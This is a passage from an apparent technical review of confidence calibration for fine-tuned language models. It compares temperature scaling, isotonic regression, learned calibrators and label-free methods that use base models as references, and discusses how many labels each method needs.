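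*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a way to fit a new temperature without labels from the new source. The method first estimates the model's accuracy on that source, then looks for a temperature that brings confidence into line with the estimate. One of the estimates the paper compares takes the share of new texts with confidence below a threshold as the error rate. This assumes that confidence falls when accuracy does. He and colleagues' RoBERTa was more confident on tweets than on Quora questions despite making more mistakes on the tweets, so such an estimate would probably have overestimated its accuracy on the tweets.

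### How many labels a temperature needs

Labels used to fit the temperature can't also be used for training. In their smallest run, Khan and Misri had only 14 labels for fitting temperatures, and they had to fit a separate one for each type of question.

If a classifier is right 85% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 14 texts has a standard error of almost 10 points, which is far too large to detect an overconfidence of 5 points. The table shows how the error shrinks with more labels. It assumes two classes and the same confidence in every answer, so the fitted temperature makes the confidence equal to the accuracy on the held-out texts. The last column shows the average gap between confidence and true accuracy that would remain after fitting.

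| Held-out labels | Standard error of accuracy | Average gap after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With 14 labeled texts, temperature scaling would on average worsen a classifier that is overconfident by 5 points. Just over 30 are needed for the average effect to be neutral. The classifier also has a 10% chance of getting all 14 texts right. The log loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the scaled classifier becomes certain of every prediction.

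Even a few labels help when the overconfidence is severe. A classifier like Tomihari and Sato's on RTE, with an accuracy of about 75% and an ECE of 21, would have an average gap of about 9 points after fitting on 14 labels. Yang and colleagues reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 4.5 with about 500 held-out texts from RTE.

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) provides some evidence from smaller validation sets. Luo, Wang and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using validation sets that average about 27 questions. The mean ECE of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B fell from 23.7 to 9.7, and that of Llama 3 70B from 12.9 to 8.4. Part of the remaining error is probably due to chance, since a typical subject has only about 250 test questions.

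Setting aside rows to fit a correction often lowers accuracy only modestly. Khan and Misri's model gained 5.5 points of accuracy when its training set grew from 143 to 564 rows, so setting aside 100 of the 564 would lower its accuracy by roughly 1 point. That loss is worth accepting if the classifier would otherwise be overconfident by 10 points or more, but not if it has trained briefly and is already nearly calibrated.

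### Cross-validation

Cross-validation makes it possible to fit a temperature without withholding any labels from the final model. With 500 labels, one could divide them into five parts and train five models, each on four of the parts. Each model classifies the part it did not train on, which gives held-out predictions for all 500 texts. One can then fit a single temperature to these predictions. At 85% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 1.6 points, compared with 3.6 points for a single held-out set of 100. A final model then trains on all 500 labels and uses the same temperature.

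Fitting the temperature by five-fold cross-validation takes about five times as much computing, which is practical when there are few labelled texts. However, the temperature is fitted to five models and then applied to a different, final one. The final model has seen 25% more labels, and fine-tuning on small datasets varies from run to run, so its logits may be on a different scale. Keeping the five models as an ensemble doesn't solve this, because averaging their predictions already lowers the confidence, and a temperature fitted to the individual models would then lower it too far. There is little direct evidence on how much these mismatches matter for fine-tuned language models.

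### Vector scaling and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every class. A classifier that is overconfident when it predicts "burn" and underconfident when it predicts "fall" needs a more flexible correction. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all the original ones. For K classes, vector scaling fits 2K parameters and matrix scaling fits K² + K, which is 20 and 110 for ten classes. Unlike temperature scaling, both can change the predicted class.

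Guo and colleagues compared these corrections on a network that classifies 200 bird species, using 2,897 validation images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 9.2 to 1.9 and vector scaling reduced it to 3.0, but matrix scaling raised it to 21.1. Matrix scaling overfitted badly because it had 40,200 parameters to fit. Even with about 14 labels per class, vector scaling did worse than a single temperature, though this result does not establish how many labels vector scaling needs.

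Isotonic regression corrects confidence by assuming only that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises. It sorts the held-out predictions by confidence and merges neighbouring groups until their accuracies are in ascending order. Each group's accuracy then becomes the corrected confidence. On the bird images, it reached an ECE of 5.2.

Isotonic regression fitted on few labels can be overconfident at the top of the scale. Unless the most confident held-out prediction is wrong, the top group has an accuracy of 100%, so the correction assigns complete certainty to every new text in that range. A single mistake there makes the log loss infinite. An accurate classifier puts many of its predictions in this range, and users are most likely to accept them without review.

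The number of labels needed depends on the number of classes and how the predictions are spread out, and the evidence does not support a general minimum. With a few hundred labels in total, a single temperature is the safer choice.

### Training a model to predict errors

Temperature scaling lowers confidence on both right and wrong answers. For T5 on MNLI, it cut the expected calibration error from 8.35 to 2.75, but the average confidence on wrong answers was still 74%. Chen and colleagues therefore tested learned calibrators, which predict whether the classifier is right.

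One correction starts by running the fine-tuned classifier on a validation set and recording which answers are correct. It then balances the set so that right and wrong answers are equally common. In the main version, a separate T5 model reads the text, the classifier's answer, and a question asking whether that answer is true or false. The probability T5 assigns to "True" replaces the classifier's original confidence.

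The table shows the ECE for two T5 classifiers, with their average confidence on right and wrong answers in brackets. The first three rows are for the classifier fine-tuned on MNLI, and the last three are for the one fine-tuned on Amazon reviews.

| Tested on | Accuracy | No correction | Temperature scaling | Separate T5 calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 8.4 (97 / 84) | 2.8 (92 / 74) | 12.2 (85 / 46) |
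| HANS | 55.1% | 37.3 (94 / 90) | 28.9 (86 / 82) | 35.3 (81 / 76) |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 54.3 (84 / 86) | 44.2 (73 / 77) | 38.7 (34 / 45) |
| Amazon | 91.0% | 4.9 (97 / 82) | 1.4 (92 / 73) | 20.7 (77 / 3) |
| SST-5 | 69.7% | 13.5 (88 / 72) | 4.9 (77 / 61) | 38.7 (42 / 19) |
| SemEval | 55.0% | 21.8 (82 / 70) | 10.4 (71 / 59) | 28.3 (42 / 11) |

On in-domain data, the calibrator was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On Amazon reviews, its confidence averaged 77% when the classifier was right and 3% when it was wrong. But its confidence was far too low overall, so its ECE was higher than with no correction.

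The balanced training set probably explains much of this pessimism. A calibrator trained on equal numbers of errors and right answers learns a base error rate of 50%. If the classifier is right 86.5% of the time, multiplying the calibrator's odds of a right answer by 0.865/0.135, or about 6.4, would correct for this. An output of 0.5 would then become 0.865. This adjustment is simple and keeps the improved ranking, but the reported ECEs do not appear to include it.

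On unfamiliar texts, the calibrator's results depended on the task. For sentiment, it still separated right answers from wrong ones well. On ANLI, its average confidence was 42%, much closer to the accuracy than the classifier's original 86%. But it assigned higher confidence to the classifier's wrong answers than to its right ones, which adjusting the odds can't fix.

Chen and colleagues also tried training the classifier itself to judge its answers, with broadly similar results. Training it on the two tasks one after the other could lower accuracy on the original task, which fell from 86% to 75% on a set of online comments. Alternating the tasks or training on both at once avoided this. A small network that took only the classifier's internal vectors as input learned almost nothing on MNLI, where its confidence averaged 89% on both right and wrong answers. The size of the calibrator and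 its training data therefore seem to matter more than whether the classifier judges itself.

The data requirements are the main obstacle for small datasets. The validation sets had 19,635 texts for MNLI and 78,741 for Amazon. The Amazon set was more than three times the size of that classifier's training set. With the smallest of three calibration sets on Amazon, the calibrator's average confidence on errors was 39% instead of 3%. If a classifier is 85% accurate, holding out 100 texts gives the calibrator about 15 errors to learn from, and a balanced set of only 30 examples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a large held-out set and that, in practice, scarce labels must be divided between the classifier and the calibrator.

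### Using the pretrained model as a reference

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 replace the held-out labels with the pretrained model's own probabilities. They rely on the finding that base models are often better calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions, though less accurate.

DACA, developed by Luo and colleagues, still fits a temperature. It uses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's on unlabelled texts, but only includes texts for which both models give the same answer. When they disagree, the base model usually gives the tuned model's answer a low probability, so including those texts raises the temperature and can make the tuned model badly underconfident.

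DACA did about as well as labelled temperature scaling on the small MMLU validation sets. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an ECE of 8.6 with DACA and 9.7 with labelled temperature scaling. The reference model can come from another model family. On medical exam questions, using the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0.

Discarding every disagreement loses useful information. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the texts on which the models disagree but gives them less weight when the base model, or several other pretrained models, assign a low probability to the tuned model's answer. Across 12 models, this lowered the average ECE on the medical questions from 6.7 with DACA to 5.1. On a standard text-classification task, sorting tweets by sentiment into three classes, the average ECE was 16.6 with DACA and 15.1 with SupportCal. Both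 values are too high for most uses of a confidence threshold.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* describes a method that adjusts the tuned model's probabilities directly. Suppose a calibrated base model always gives an event a probability of 50%, while the tuned model says 10% for half the cases and 70% for the rest. The tuned model's average is 40%, so it can't be calibrated too. The smallest adjustment in squared difference that removes the contradiction raises the tuned model's probabilities to 20% and 80%. If the base model is calibrated, such an adjustment always lowers the expected loss. The table compares this method's ECE with that of two ways of fitting a temperature, for three instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters.

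| Model and questions | No correction | Temperature, with labels | DACA | Direct adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 12.69 | 4.26 | 9.85 | 3.48 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 25.26 | 3.64 | 4.53 | 13.40 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 16.56 | 4.45 | 9.14 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 13.55 | 2.66 | 6.31 | 6.38 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 20.97 | 4.71 | 7.40 | 10.54 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 16.91 | 11.11 | 16.74 | 5.71 |

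Correction using labels gave the lowest ECE in three of the six cases, and direct adjustment did in the other three. However, a user needs labels to tell which label-free method has worked. Direct adjustment left a large error for Llama, whose base model gave low confidence to unusually many answers. DACA barely helped Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model itself had an ECE of 13.5.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, use the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer as the confidence, instead of applying a temperature. This requires running both models, so they also trained a version that needs less computation, which converts the tuned model's internal vectors into approximations of the base model's. With the full version, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on trivia questions fell from 17.3 to 3.1, close to the 2.3 from temperature scaling with labelled data. On SQuAD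 it fell only from 52.6 to 29.6, while labelled scaling reached 9.1. The base model evidently also gave many of the wrong answers high probabilities. A related method in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also comes close to labelled scaling in its reliability diagrams.

It is uncertain how well any of this would work for a fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa classifier. In the standard setup, the pretrained model has no class probabilities to serve as a reference. One could derive them from its predictions for label words, but these may be poorly calibrated, and the pretrained model would often disagree with the fine-tuned classifier.

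The starting model can also be worse calibrated than the fine-tuned one. In Schwager and colleagues' experiment on predicting likes, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the calibration error. Using the starting model as a reference could have undone that improvement, and detecting this would have required labelled examples.
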